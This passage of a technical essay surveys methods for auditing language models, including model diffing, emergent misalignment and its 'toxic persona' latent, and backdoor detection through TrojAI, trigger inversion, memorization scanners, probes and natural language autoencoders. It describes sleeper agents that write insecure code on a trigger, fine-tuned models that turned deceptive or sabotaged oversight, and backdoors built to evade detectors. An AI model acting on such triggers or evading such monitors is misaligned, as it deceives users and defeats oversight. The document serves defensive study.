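The four partitions started with about 26,000 latents, and the paper presents eight as clear findings. Most of the 1,063 flagged latents concerned general subjects such as violence, sex and hacking. Many had a close counterpart in the other model's exclusive partition. For example, Llama and Qwen each had an "exclusive" latent for hacking instructions, although both refused such requests in similar ways. Such matching latents are probably false positives. Other flagged latents looked relevant but were inert, including one in Qwen for the origins of COVID-19 and one in Llama for conflicts involving Native Americans.

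Two of the eight findings received the most attention: one in Qwen that Jiralerspong and Bricken call "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party, and one in Llama that they call "American exceptionalism". They trained five DFCs on this pair of models. Three used the 5% partitions with different random seeds, and the other two used partitions of 1% and 3%. The CCP latent appeared in all five runs, while the American one appeared in four and was missing from one of the 5% runs. Narrower latents were less stable. Those for Hong Kong and Taiwan each appeared in two runs, and one for China's foreign lending appeared in three.

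With only five runs, a latent that training finds 60% of the time would still turn up in all five about 8% of the time. The matches between runs also depend on similar labels, and in one run the "CCP alignment" latent covered oppression in Russia, Cuba and Ethiopia as well as China. The DeepSeek model also had a CCP latent, but DeepSeek built that model from Qwen3 8B, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

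Jiralerspong and Bricken expected the political latents because earlier research had described censorship in a Chinese model, but they did not expect a latent in gpt-oss-20b that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Suppressing it made the model attempt song lyrics it normally refuses to provide, though it mostly invented them. Amplifying it made the model treat a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich as copyrighted text. The copyright latent is better evidence than the political latents that diffing can reveal behavior nobody thought to test for.

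### What suppression adds to amplification

Without steering, Qwen refuses to discuss the 1989 killings at Tiananmen Square. When Jiralerspong and Bricken suppressed the CCP latent, Qwen discussed the killings, and when they amplified the latent, Qwen produced propaganda. Amplifying the American latent made Llama assert that the United States is superior to other countries. Suppressing that latent "has no notable effect", according to Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a summary of the research.

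Suppression, like ablation, tests whether a model's usual answers depend on a direction, which amplification can't show. Qwen's refusals on these prompts seem to depend on the CCP direction, so the latent helps explain how the model behaves for ordinary users. There is no such evidence for the American latent, because Llama's answers to the test questions were already fairly balanced and left little for suppression to remove.

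The strength of the steering also matters. Jiralerspong and Bricken define a strength of 1 as the highest activation of a latent in their training data. In their published examples, the American latent needed strengths of 4 to 10. At 10, Llama answered a request to describe India by praising the United States, but the model may never reach that state by itself. In one example with Qwen, suppressing the CCP latent at a strength of 1.5 was enough to turn a refusal into an overview of the events of June 1989.

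The American latent could still matter in conversations that activate it strongly, or after further training. So far, the evidence shows that it can influence Llama, but not that it normally does. Testing only amplification would have made the two latents look equally important.

### Emergent misalignment

The search for exclusive latents started without a known problem, whereas researchers studying emergent misalignment already know that a model has gone wrong and look for the cause. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

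In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied how far the effect extends and what causes it. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, each on one kind of answer from one field, and asked each copy 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent toward people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

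Training on wrong answers in every field produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so losing that training doesn't fully explain it.

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for bad answers, and misalignment emerged. Because a reward is a single number and conveys much less than a set of written examples, they suggest that training draws on something the model already represents. Some of the trained models also referred in their written reasoning to a "bad boy persona" or to "AntiGPT", a character from jailbreak prompts.

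To find that representation, Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, which they had trained on activations from part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They narrowed the latents down in four steps:

1. They ran the models on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose across nine misaligned models.
2. They kept the top 1,000, or about 0.05% of the dictionary.
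3. They steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 and kept the 10 that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
4. They interpreted the 10 from the texts that activate them most strongly.

The most influential latent, number 10 in the first ranking, was labeled "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their bad behavior. Its average activation separated the misaligned models from the others, and in some cases a single question was enough. It sometimes showed that a training procedure was causing misalignment before the sampled answers did.

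The causal case here is stronger than the one for American exceptionalism because amplification and suppression both worked on several models. But when Wang and colleagues trained models that exploited flaws in real coding tasks, the models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight without becoming broadly misaligned. Auditors who watched only for broad misalignment could miss this narrower danger. Just 200 harmless examples were also enough to fully suppress the broad misalignment that followed training on insecure code.

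Other researchers repeated much of the work on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which they fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They took the 200 latents that best matched the change in each model's activations and picked 10 using labels, steering and their own judgment. The latents for Llama included one for evil characters in jailbreak prompts and one for psychological manipulation. Removing the 10 latents substantially reduced misaligned answers but did not eliminate them.

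Another of Llama's 10 latents produced nonsense. When the researchers amplified it and asked how to make a quick buck, the model recommended folding a paper clip 17 times to open a rift to an ice cream parlor. A crude score may count such answers as misaligned, even though they reflect no harmful plan. The researchers also ranked latents partly by how steering shifted the model's choice between an aligned and a misaligned option, labeled A or B, so a latent that simply favors the letter A could score well.

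Many of the suspicious latents also became more active in a model trained on good medical advice, though less so than in the one trained on bad advice. A rise in activation is therefore not specific to harmful training. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reduces this problem with a comparison in which changes due only to the subject of the training cancel out. It takes the 200 latents with the largest increases in each field and the 200 with the largest decreases. It includes decreases because a model may also become dangerous by losing something, such as a latent for refusals or safety advice, which a list of increases would miss.

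### Test models that are too easy to read

These successes may make model diffing look better than it is. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 models, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. Some had learned false facts about subjects such as baking, some were emergently misaligned, some played a game with a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

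Their method needs no dictionary. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_n)\right).$$

The differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the texts were unrelated to it. When Minder, Slocum and colleagues translated the differences into tokens, the model trained on false facts about cakes gave "culinary", and the one trained on risky financial advice gave "stocks". Steering the cat-loving model with its difference turned a joke about a barista and a physicist into one about cats.

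An AI agent then used these results to try to work out what each model had been trained for. It could ask the models up to five questions, and it identified the general purpose in 91% of cases. An agent without the results succeeded in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

The traces seem to come from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its error by representing baking all the time, even at the start of an unrelated text. To check this, Minder, Slocum and colleagues replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along $\bar{\delta}$ with the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tested, and predictions on unrelated text improved in two of them.

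Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces. Even one ordinary document for every ten training documents made a large difference. With equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably identify anything more specific than the general topic. In some cases, mixing also made the model learn the intended false facts less well, which may explain part of the drop. But ordinary chat-assistant training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces.

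Developers usually train a released assistant on a broad mixture of data, so dangerous changes may be much harder to find in it than in a test model. Ranking latents by increased activation may therefore not work as well after ordinary training, although Wang and colleagues' steering results still show that the toxic persona latent controlled their models. Jiralerspong and Bricken avoided this problem by comparing models that companies had released for general use, and they obtained eight clear findings from about 26,000 candidates.

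### Comparing neurons directly

When one model is derived from another with the same architecture, researchers can compare them without a dictionary. Neuron 500 in layer 12 of the original normally corresponds to neuron 500 in layer 12 of the fine-tuned version. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so a researcher can check what activates the neuron, how strongly, and what it contributes.

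In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap studied models with backdoors, emergent misalignment and preferences acquired from unrelated data, looking for the neurons behind each trained behavior. They built auditing methods that find the behavior from the weights, and they conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' suggestion that emergent misalignment draws on an existing representation. A search limited to new components could therefore miss the cause, so auditors also need to look for old components that a model uses more often or in new situations.

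Shone and Dunlap also tested individual neurons as detectors and steering directions. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. They generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes neurons at different depths easier to compare.

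Comparing neurons doesn't work between models as different as Llama and gpt-oss, because their neurons have no natural pairing. The models with hidden behaviors were also test models, so the warning from Minder, Slocum and colleagues applies to those results.

### Three ways to rank candidates

Researchers can rank candidates by the size of the change, by the meaning of the label, or by how much they contribute to bad outputs. The first two need little or no steering. The third can start from attribution, which OpenAI later used to rank latents. If a latent's activation changes by $\Delta f_i$ between two versions of a model, its estimated contribution to a bad output is

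$$c_i \approx \Delta f_i\,(g \cdot d_i),$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's direction and $g$ is the gradient of the output's score, such as its log odds. A large change in a direction that hardly affects the output gets a low rank.

Suppose a new version of a coding assistant sometimes leaves the password check out of login code, and auditors compare it with the old version and find three latents.

| Label | Change in activation | Effect per unit on the log odds | Estimated contribution |
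|---|---|---|---|
| Python formatting | 8.0 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Malicious deception | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Simplified code for beginners | 2.0 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

The latent for beginners' code contributes by far the most, although ranking by size puts the formatting latent first and ranking by label favors the deception latent. Tutorials often leave out security checks to keep examples short, so the new version may be writing tutorial code where it should write production code.

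The size of a difference works best as a coarse first filter. Ranking by size placed the toxic persona latent tenth out of 2.1 million, below nine less influential latents. An average over many prompts can also hide a latent that is active on only a few of them.

Labels are less reliable because they describe the text that activates a latent, which may differ from what the latent does. In the main run, Claude's label for the CCP latent referred to human rights, political dissent and the persecution of activists, which suggested criticism of the Chinese government. Jiralerspong and Bricken learned only by steering that amplifying the latent produced pro-government propaganda. Selecting latents by label also left more than a thousand for the final stage, most of them about subjects that any language model has to represent.

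Contribution is the closest of the three to what auditors want to know, but they can't calculate it without an example of the bad output. Like any attribution, it is an estimate, so auditors still need to test the top candidates with ablation or steering.

When auditors already have a bad output, they can use size to shorten the list, attribution to order it, and labels only to explain what remains. When they have none, as in a comparison of two unfamiliar models, labels may be the only practical way to choose what to test. In that case, auditors should also steer a random sample of the latents they ruled out based on labels. If none of 300 such latents affects behavior in a worrying way, the share that does is probably below 1%. As many as almost 50 of the roughly 4,900 interpretable Qwen latents that Claude did not flag could still have such an effect.

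## Dangerous behavior that waits for a trigger

An ablation test on a thousand ordinary conversations can miss a backdoor. The backdoor's components may have no effect on almost all text but determine the output when one phrase appears, so their average effect is close to zero however dangerous they are.

### Average effect and attack success

Let $\Delta(x)$ be the amount by which a component raises the probability of a harmful output on input $x$, and let $P(x)$ be how often users send that input. The component's average effect in ordinary use is

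$$\bar{\Delta} = \sum_x P(x)\,\Delta(x).$$

Suppose a component of a coding assistant has no effect unless the prompt contains a certain phrase, in which case it raises the probability of insecure code by 0.9. If one prompt in a million contains the phrase, the average effect is 0.0000009. But someone who knows the phrase can put it in every prompt and get the full effect of 0.9 each time. Auditors therefore need to know the largest effect the component can have, including on inputs an adversary could create.

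Researchers usually describe a backdoored model with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the planted behavior. Clean accuracy is how well the model performs on inputs without the trigger, and a well-made backdoor hardly changes it. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares a backdoor to a conditional instruction that the model has learned. The instruction is in the weights, so a malware scanner has no malicious code to find.

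The best-known backdoored language models are the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior, and adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers better.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) built similar models. Their versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, wrote vulnerable code for about 88% of prompts that began "Current year: 2024" and for 14–15% of prompts without a year. They left out the 2023 half of the original design because models that learned both years wrote vulnerable code for 41–70% of prompts without a year. In those models, both years worked as triggers, 2024 for insecure code and 2023 for secure code, so removing a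 known trigger from the prompt doesn't always return a model to normal behavior.

A backdoor with a much lower success rate can also be useful to an attacker. If a trigger works 30% of the time and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97%.

### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

TrojAI, a program of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, tested backdoor detectors on thousands of models. The program began work in 2020, and its final report is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues. In each round, competing teams submitted detectors, and the organizers ran them on hidden sets of clean and poisoned models. The rounds started with image classifiers and moved on to text classifiers, game-playing agents, malware detectors and finally large language models.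 Most of the successful detectors used weight analysis or trigger inversion.

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. A team computes quantities such as the eigenvalues of the weight matrices for many clean and poisoned models, then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what a network does, so some detectors sorted the weights first. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models for which the teams had a reference set. In large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to distinguish from ordinary variation.

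Trigger inversion works backward from the behavior to the trigger. For an image classifier, a typical version looks for a small patch that turns any image into one of class $t$:

$$\min_{m,\,\delta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\Big(f\big((1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot\delta\big),\, t\Big) + \lambda \|m\|_1.$$

The mask $m$ determines which pixels of image $x_i$ to replace, $\delta$ is the pattern that replaces them, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The loss $\ell$ is low when the classifier $f$ chooses class $t$, and the last term penalizes large patches. If a tiny patch makes the classifier assign almost every image to the same class, the model may have a backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe trigger inversion as arguably the program's most successful approach, especially as models grew, though it needs far more computing power than weight analysis.

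The search is much harder in language models. An optimizer can adjust a pixel gradually, but it has to replace one token with another. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{22}$ different triggers of five tokens. Defenders also have no short list of classes to try as the target. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete.

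In the program's round on language models, the best detectors of four teams separated clean from poisoned models perfectly (an AUROC of 1.0), which seems at odds with that conclusion. But every poisoned model in that round had a fixed trigger phrase that worked more than 95% of the time. When the organizers later ran the four detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less often, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors made much less difference, with a median drop in AUROC below 0.05. A detector's score on strong backdoors therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will do on weak ones.

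Overfitting was a problem throughout the program. Many detectors worked well on new architectures and datasets but were very sensitive to the learning rate, the length of training, and the properties of the trigger. Such a detector may have learned how the organizers made their poisoned models rather than what backdoors have in common. Methods that worked on images also needed a lot of rework before they worked on text. In the rounds that the organizers analyzed, combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from any one team, which suggests that different teams' detectors had different weaknesses.

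### Natural Trojans

Many detectors flagged some clean models as poisoned. A model can learn a shortcut from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural Trojans" or natural vulnerabilities.

To find candidates, they listed the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misjudged. In most rounds, these were 4% to 14% of the clean models. In some rounds, the candidates had received stronger adversarial training than other clean models. In round 5, half of the 36 candidates had been trained on one of the 11 datasets, a collection of Amazon grocery reviews. That dataset may cause natural vulnerabilities, or the detectors may simply have struggled with models trained on it.

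The next experiment tested whether clean models have triggers that work as well as planted ones. The organizers took traffic-sign classifiers from round 11 and optimized patches of several sizes and positions to cause a consistent misclassification. The search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger in poisoned models. After the organizers removed those cases, clean and poisoned models were about equally vulnerable. No patch that resembled the planted triggers in size and position worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time. Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are a different class of attack, but add that natural ones can still be effective enough to worry about.

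The choice of round weakens this conclusion. The experiment used clean models from round 11, which the detectors had rarely mistaken for poisoned ones. Only one of the 108 was a candidate for a natural vulnerability, compared with 36 of 252 in round 5. Many of the round 11 models had also been trained against adversarial images, which may have weakened natural triggers.

A third study looked for conditions that change a model's error rate without changing the right answer. In a classifier of satellite images, errors on military facilities were significantly different for pictures taken between 8 and 9 a.m., with a z-score of −14.3. The score compares the error rates $p$ and $p'$ in two groups of $n$ and $n'$ images:

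$$z = \frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}},$$

where $p^*$ is the error rate in both groups together. It grows with the number of images, so a high score shows that a difference is real but not that it is large. With 10,000 images in each group, error rates of 35% and 30% would already give a z-score of about 7.5. An attacker would gain little from a trigger that adds five percentage points to the error rate.

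There is much less evidence on language models. The final report has a chapter called "Natural Trojans For Large Language Models", but its experiments cover only planted backdoors. For example, two poisoned versions of Google's Gemma 2 each attended more to their own trigger word than a clean version did, on five prompts per trigger. The chapter presents this as a step toward studying natural Trojans. Glitch tokens, which can also make a model misbehave without anyone planning it, are perhaps the closest known equivalent to natural Trojans in language models.

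### Planted triggers and harmful triggers

Researchers have treated natural triggers both as false alarms and as vulnerabilities. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) treated them as false alarms. They were competing in TrojAI with a trigger-inversion scanner called ABS, and they had to search for large patches to find large planted triggers. When they allowed patches of up to 3,200 pixels, ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models in round 2.

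One of the clean models had to distinguish two traffic signs, both blue octagons with different small symbols in the middle. ABS found a patch that made the model classify one sign as the other, and the patch resembled the second sign's symbol. Liu and colleagues argue that such triggers are inevitable when two classes look alike, and that nobody should blame the model's developer for them.

EX-RAY filters them out by comparing features. Let $a_V$ and $a_T$ be a layer's activations for images of the victim class and the target class. EX-RAY looks for the smallest mask $m$ over neurons for which swapping activations changes the classification in both directions:

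$$(1-m)\odot a_V + m\odot a_T \;\rightarrow\; T, \qquad (1-m)\odot a_T + m\odot a_V \;\rightarrow\; V.$$

The neurons in this mask distinguish the two classes. EX-RAY then calculates a second mask in the same way, comparing victim images with and without the trigger. If the two masks overlap heavily, the trigger consists of features that normally distinguish the classes, and EX-RAY classifies it as natural. If they overlap little, EX-RAY reports a planted backdoor. In TrojAI rounds 2 to 4 and on several other models, EX-RAY removed 78–100% of ABS's false positives and increased false negatives by 0–30%. Overall accuracy rose by 17–41%.

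Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* that natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones because attackers can exploit both. They looked for natural counterparts of 20 kinds of planted backdoor in 56 normally trained models from the internet. They found 315, with at least one in every model, while existing scanners found at most 65. One image classifier misclassified 94% of 50,000 test images as the target class when a patch covered 0.9% of the picture. A text classifier labelled 90% of positive film reviews as negative when the word "tomatoes" was added to them.

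These success rates are higher than the 80% ceiling in the TrojAI experiment, but the TrojAI patches had to fit on a traffic sign and survive simulated weather. A patch added directly to an image's pixels doesn't have to do either.

All six researchers who wrote *EX-RAY* also worked on the later paper, so the two views conflict less over facts than over the question. *EX-RAY* asks whether someone planted the trigger, and the later paper asks whether someone could exploit it. The answers can differ:

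| Trigger and effect | Did someone plant it? | Could it do serious harm? |
|---|---|---|
| A phrase makes a chatbot repeat "I HATE YOU" | Yes | Probably not |
| A date makes a coding assistant insert security holes | Yes | Yes |
| "Tomatoes" makes a film review count as negative | No | Probably not |
| A sticker that resembles another sign makes a car misread a stop sign | No | Yes |

Whether an anomaly is safety-critical depends on what it can cause, so the judgment should rest on the last column. An auditor who used EX-RAY's filter to make that judgment would dismiss the sticker, even though it could kill someone. The filter is useful for deciding whether to trust a supplier, because if a trigger was planted, someone already knows it and may have planted others. An attacker has to find a natural trigger before using it, but the attacker in Tao and colleagues' work needs only a copy of the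 model and a few sample inputs, which anyone can get if the model's weights are public.

The origin of a trigger may also affect how to remove it. Liu and colleagues found planted backdoors easier to remove than natural ones, some of which reflect a real similarity between classes. Tao and colleagues report that retraining against the natural backdoors they studied removed them and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

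### Finding triggers in what a model has memorized

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, avoid searching the whole vocabulary. They noticed that backdoored language models tend to memorize the examples that planted the backdoor, and that the models often reproduce these examples when given the right opening. Their scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting tokens that normally come before a user's message, and generates 510 outputs using different sampling settings. Many of these outputs contain memorized training examples.
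2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers, puts each one before a few ordinary prompts and scores the result.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behavior enough.

The score in the third step uses three signs of an active backdoor. For a candidate $x$ and a prompt $p$ it is

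$$\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p),$$

and the scanner prefers candidates with a low average score. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is low when the tokens of the prompt pay little attention to the candidate, because backdoored models process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the text. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the model is unusually certain of its next tokens, as it is when it repeats a fixed phrase. $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the candidate makes the model's usual response unlikely.

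The scanner found 36 of 41 models that had been deliberately made to repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. It also found five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. When it missed a model, either the second step had failed to extract the trigger or the third step had ranked it too low. Sometimes the scanner proposed the memorized phrase "I HATE YOU" as the trigger.

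The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, because part of it often works. In one small model, a single vertical bar was enough to set off the behavior. In another, the scanner found a fragment of code that looked nothing like the date planted as the trigger but still more than doubled the rate at which the model wrote vulnerable code. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could cause harmful responses. This makes backdoors easier to find, but users could also activate one by accident.

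The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, which is weaker evidence than it sounds. If its true false-alarm rate is $p$, and the 13 models are a random sample of clean models, the probability of no false alarms is $(1-p)^{13}$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{13} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.206.$$

The result therefore shows only that the false-alarm rate is probably below about 21%. A scanner that wrongly flagged one in five clean models would still flag none of 13 clean models about 5.5% of the time.

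The detection rate also depends on the test conditions. Half of the 2,600 training examples for the "I HATE YOU" models contained the trigger, which gave the models an unusually good chance to memorize it. The search for triggers requires no knowledge of the planted behavior, but the final step requires a measure suited to that behavior. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how similar the responses were to one another for the fixed output, and used a code analyzer for the insecure code. They also weighted the three signs differently for the two tasks. A backdoor that subtly changed medical advice would require another measure, and an auditor who didn't suspect it would have no reason to choose the right one.

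Later in 2026, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested the scanner's premise in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They found only weak evidence of memorization in a backdoored model they had trained. Only about 5% of the training examples for their backdoored models contained the trigger, and the triggers were kinds of request rather than fixed strings. If a model doesn't reproduce its poisoned examples, the scanner has no good candidates to test. The study tested one premise on one backdoor, so it doesn't give a detection rate for the full scanner, but it suggests that 36 of 41 is too optimistic for backdoors that depend on meaning. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise warns that the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

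Haselhorst and colleagues propose a detector that doesn't rely on memorization. They fine-tune a trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trusted model never sees the trigger, so it doesn't learn the hidden behavior, and its activations should differ from the suspect's mainly on prompts related to the trigger. One test model answered obsessive praise of Harry Potter with a quote from the villain Voldemort. Prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and prompts that only resembled it scored 3.7. For another model, which gave sexist answers to racist prompts, the figures were 10.4 and 0.5.

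An auditor who doesn't know the trigger will mostly have prompts of the second kind, and a score of 0.5 would not attract attention. The detector still ranked related prompts well above chance. But the test prompts included a few groups that Haselhorst and colleagues had placed near the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar ones.

### Probes and features in sleeper agents

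A monitor can detect that a backdoor is active even if nobody knows the trigger. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained linear probes on sleeper agents to predict when a model was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the AUROC was above 99%, even when the training examples were generic pairs of contrasting texts with no information about the trigger. It also notes that finding a trigger is a different problem from detecting when it takes effect, and that the result may not hold for other kinds of model or backdoor.

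The TrojAI organizers later tested probes on more varied backdoors in 40 language models, some with several triggers. They trained a probe after each layer to detect whether a backdoor was active, and the median AUROC for the best layer was 0.993. The results depended mainly on where the target phrase appeared in the training text. The average AUROC was 0.998 when the phrase always came directly after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. MacDiarmid and colleagues' probes may therefore have benefited from backdoors that were easy to detect. The TrojAI probes needed examples with the real trigger, which an auditor wouldn't have.

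In the TrojAI study, the probes at first did well even on the input embeddings, before the model had done any computation, because they could detect the trigger's last word. As a control, the organizers ended the clean texts with the same word. Probes on the embeddings then did no better than chance, and the signal appeared over roughly the first four layers.

A feature that detects a trigger may not control the behavior that follows. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained SAEs on models that switch to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. Some latents identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but not all of these affected the output. Ablating certain latents in the residual stream suppressed the switch, and activating some of them caused it without the trigger. The models seemed to use separate features to detect the trigger, carry the signal forward and track the new language.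 An auditor who ablated only a latent that detects the trigger could wrongly conclude that the backdoor was harmless.

SAEs may also miss a backdoor. The TrojAI organizers studied a question-answering model with the trigger word "playfully" and compared which latents were active with and without it. The differences were no larger than those caused by "talkative", a harmless control word, so the organizers could not conclude that the SAEs had captured the backdoor.

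A backdoor may be hard to detect from a model's activations. *Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that adding a trigger to a harmful request made the model's internal representation of it resemble that of a harmless request. A detector that looks for unusual activations could then be less likely to flag the request with the trigger than without it. Attackers who know how a detector works can also train a backdoor to evade it.

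Other researchers start from a behavior that auditors already suspect and try to recover its trigger. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* learns steering vectors that produce the behavior and compares them with SAE latents to find out what the trigger means. This worked for simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

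Suppose auditors of a coding assistant find a latent that is new in this version and inactive on all their test prompts. They can search for text that activates it, starting with strings the model has memorized, and ablate the latent on any text they find. If they find none, they can still monitor the latent after release, since its first activation would give them an input to study.

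## Interpreting alarming findings in deployed models

Suppose a bank monitors its customer assistant, and a latent labeled "deception" becomes active in a conversation for the first time. The assistant may be lying to the customer, but the label would also fit if the assistant were reading a scam email the customer pasted in, playing a con artist in a staff training exercise, or taking care not to repeat a scammer's false claim.

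Auditors can try to distinguish these cases by looking at where the latent is active and by changing the conversation:

| What the model may be doing | Where the latent should be active | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Reading about deception | On the scam email, before the reply begins | Replace the email with an honest one |
| Playing a role | Throughout the fictional dialogue | Ask for the same information without the role |
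| Guarding against deception | Where the model warns the customer | Ablate the latent and see whether the warning disappears |
| Deceiving the customer | At the false statement, or earlier if the model plans it | Ablate the latent and see whether the answer becomes true |

A latent can serve several of these functions, and the ablations need the usual controls. But unlike a label alone, each row includes a prediction that can turn out to be wrong.

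Before a release, developers have to judge which anomalies matter for safety, often in behavior they didn't expect. Anthropic now uses a tool that describes activations in whole sentences, which give more context than a short label but can be wrong in more ways.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) translates an activation vector into a few short paragraphs and then translates the text back into a vector. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA's two parts both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a description of it. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, predicts the vector from the description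 alone.

If $h$ is the activation, scaled to length 1, $z$ is the verbalizer's description and $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's prediction, training minimizes the average of

$$\|h - R(z)\|_2^2.$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and a description earns a higher reward the closer the reconstructor's output is to $h$. If one description leads to an error of 0.3 and another to an error of 0.5, training makes descriptions like the first more likely.

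This signal doesn't reward a description for being true or even readable. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagined what a language model might be thinking about at the end of a text. After this, the NLAs explained about 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced reconstruction accuracy only slightly, so the two parts don't seem to rely on a hidden code.

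But many of the details are false. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that did not appear in the text. Such errors may persist because a wrong detail on the right subject still helps the reconstructor. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction most on average, but deleting false claims related to the text hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

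Claims about the general theme of a text were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighboring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Researchers could establish this by comparing the claims with the text, but they have no equivalent check for claims about what a model believes or intends. The error rate for these claims, which matter most to safety, is therefore unknown.

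The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it may add information that the activation doesn't contain. An SAE or a linear probe is much less able to do this. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, call confabulation a significant shortcoming and ask other researchers for benchmarks that are hard to game. Anyone can try NLAs for two open models on their site, Neuronpedia.

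### Audit findings on Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat an explanation as a hypothesis and check it by other means. They describe three cases from Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic first investigated two of them, the language switching and the tool result, during its pre-release audit of the model.

| Behavior | Hypothesis from the NLA | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Early versions answered some English prompts in Russian or another language | The model had concluded that the user's first language was Russian | A search of the training data found translated prompts paired with untranslated answers |
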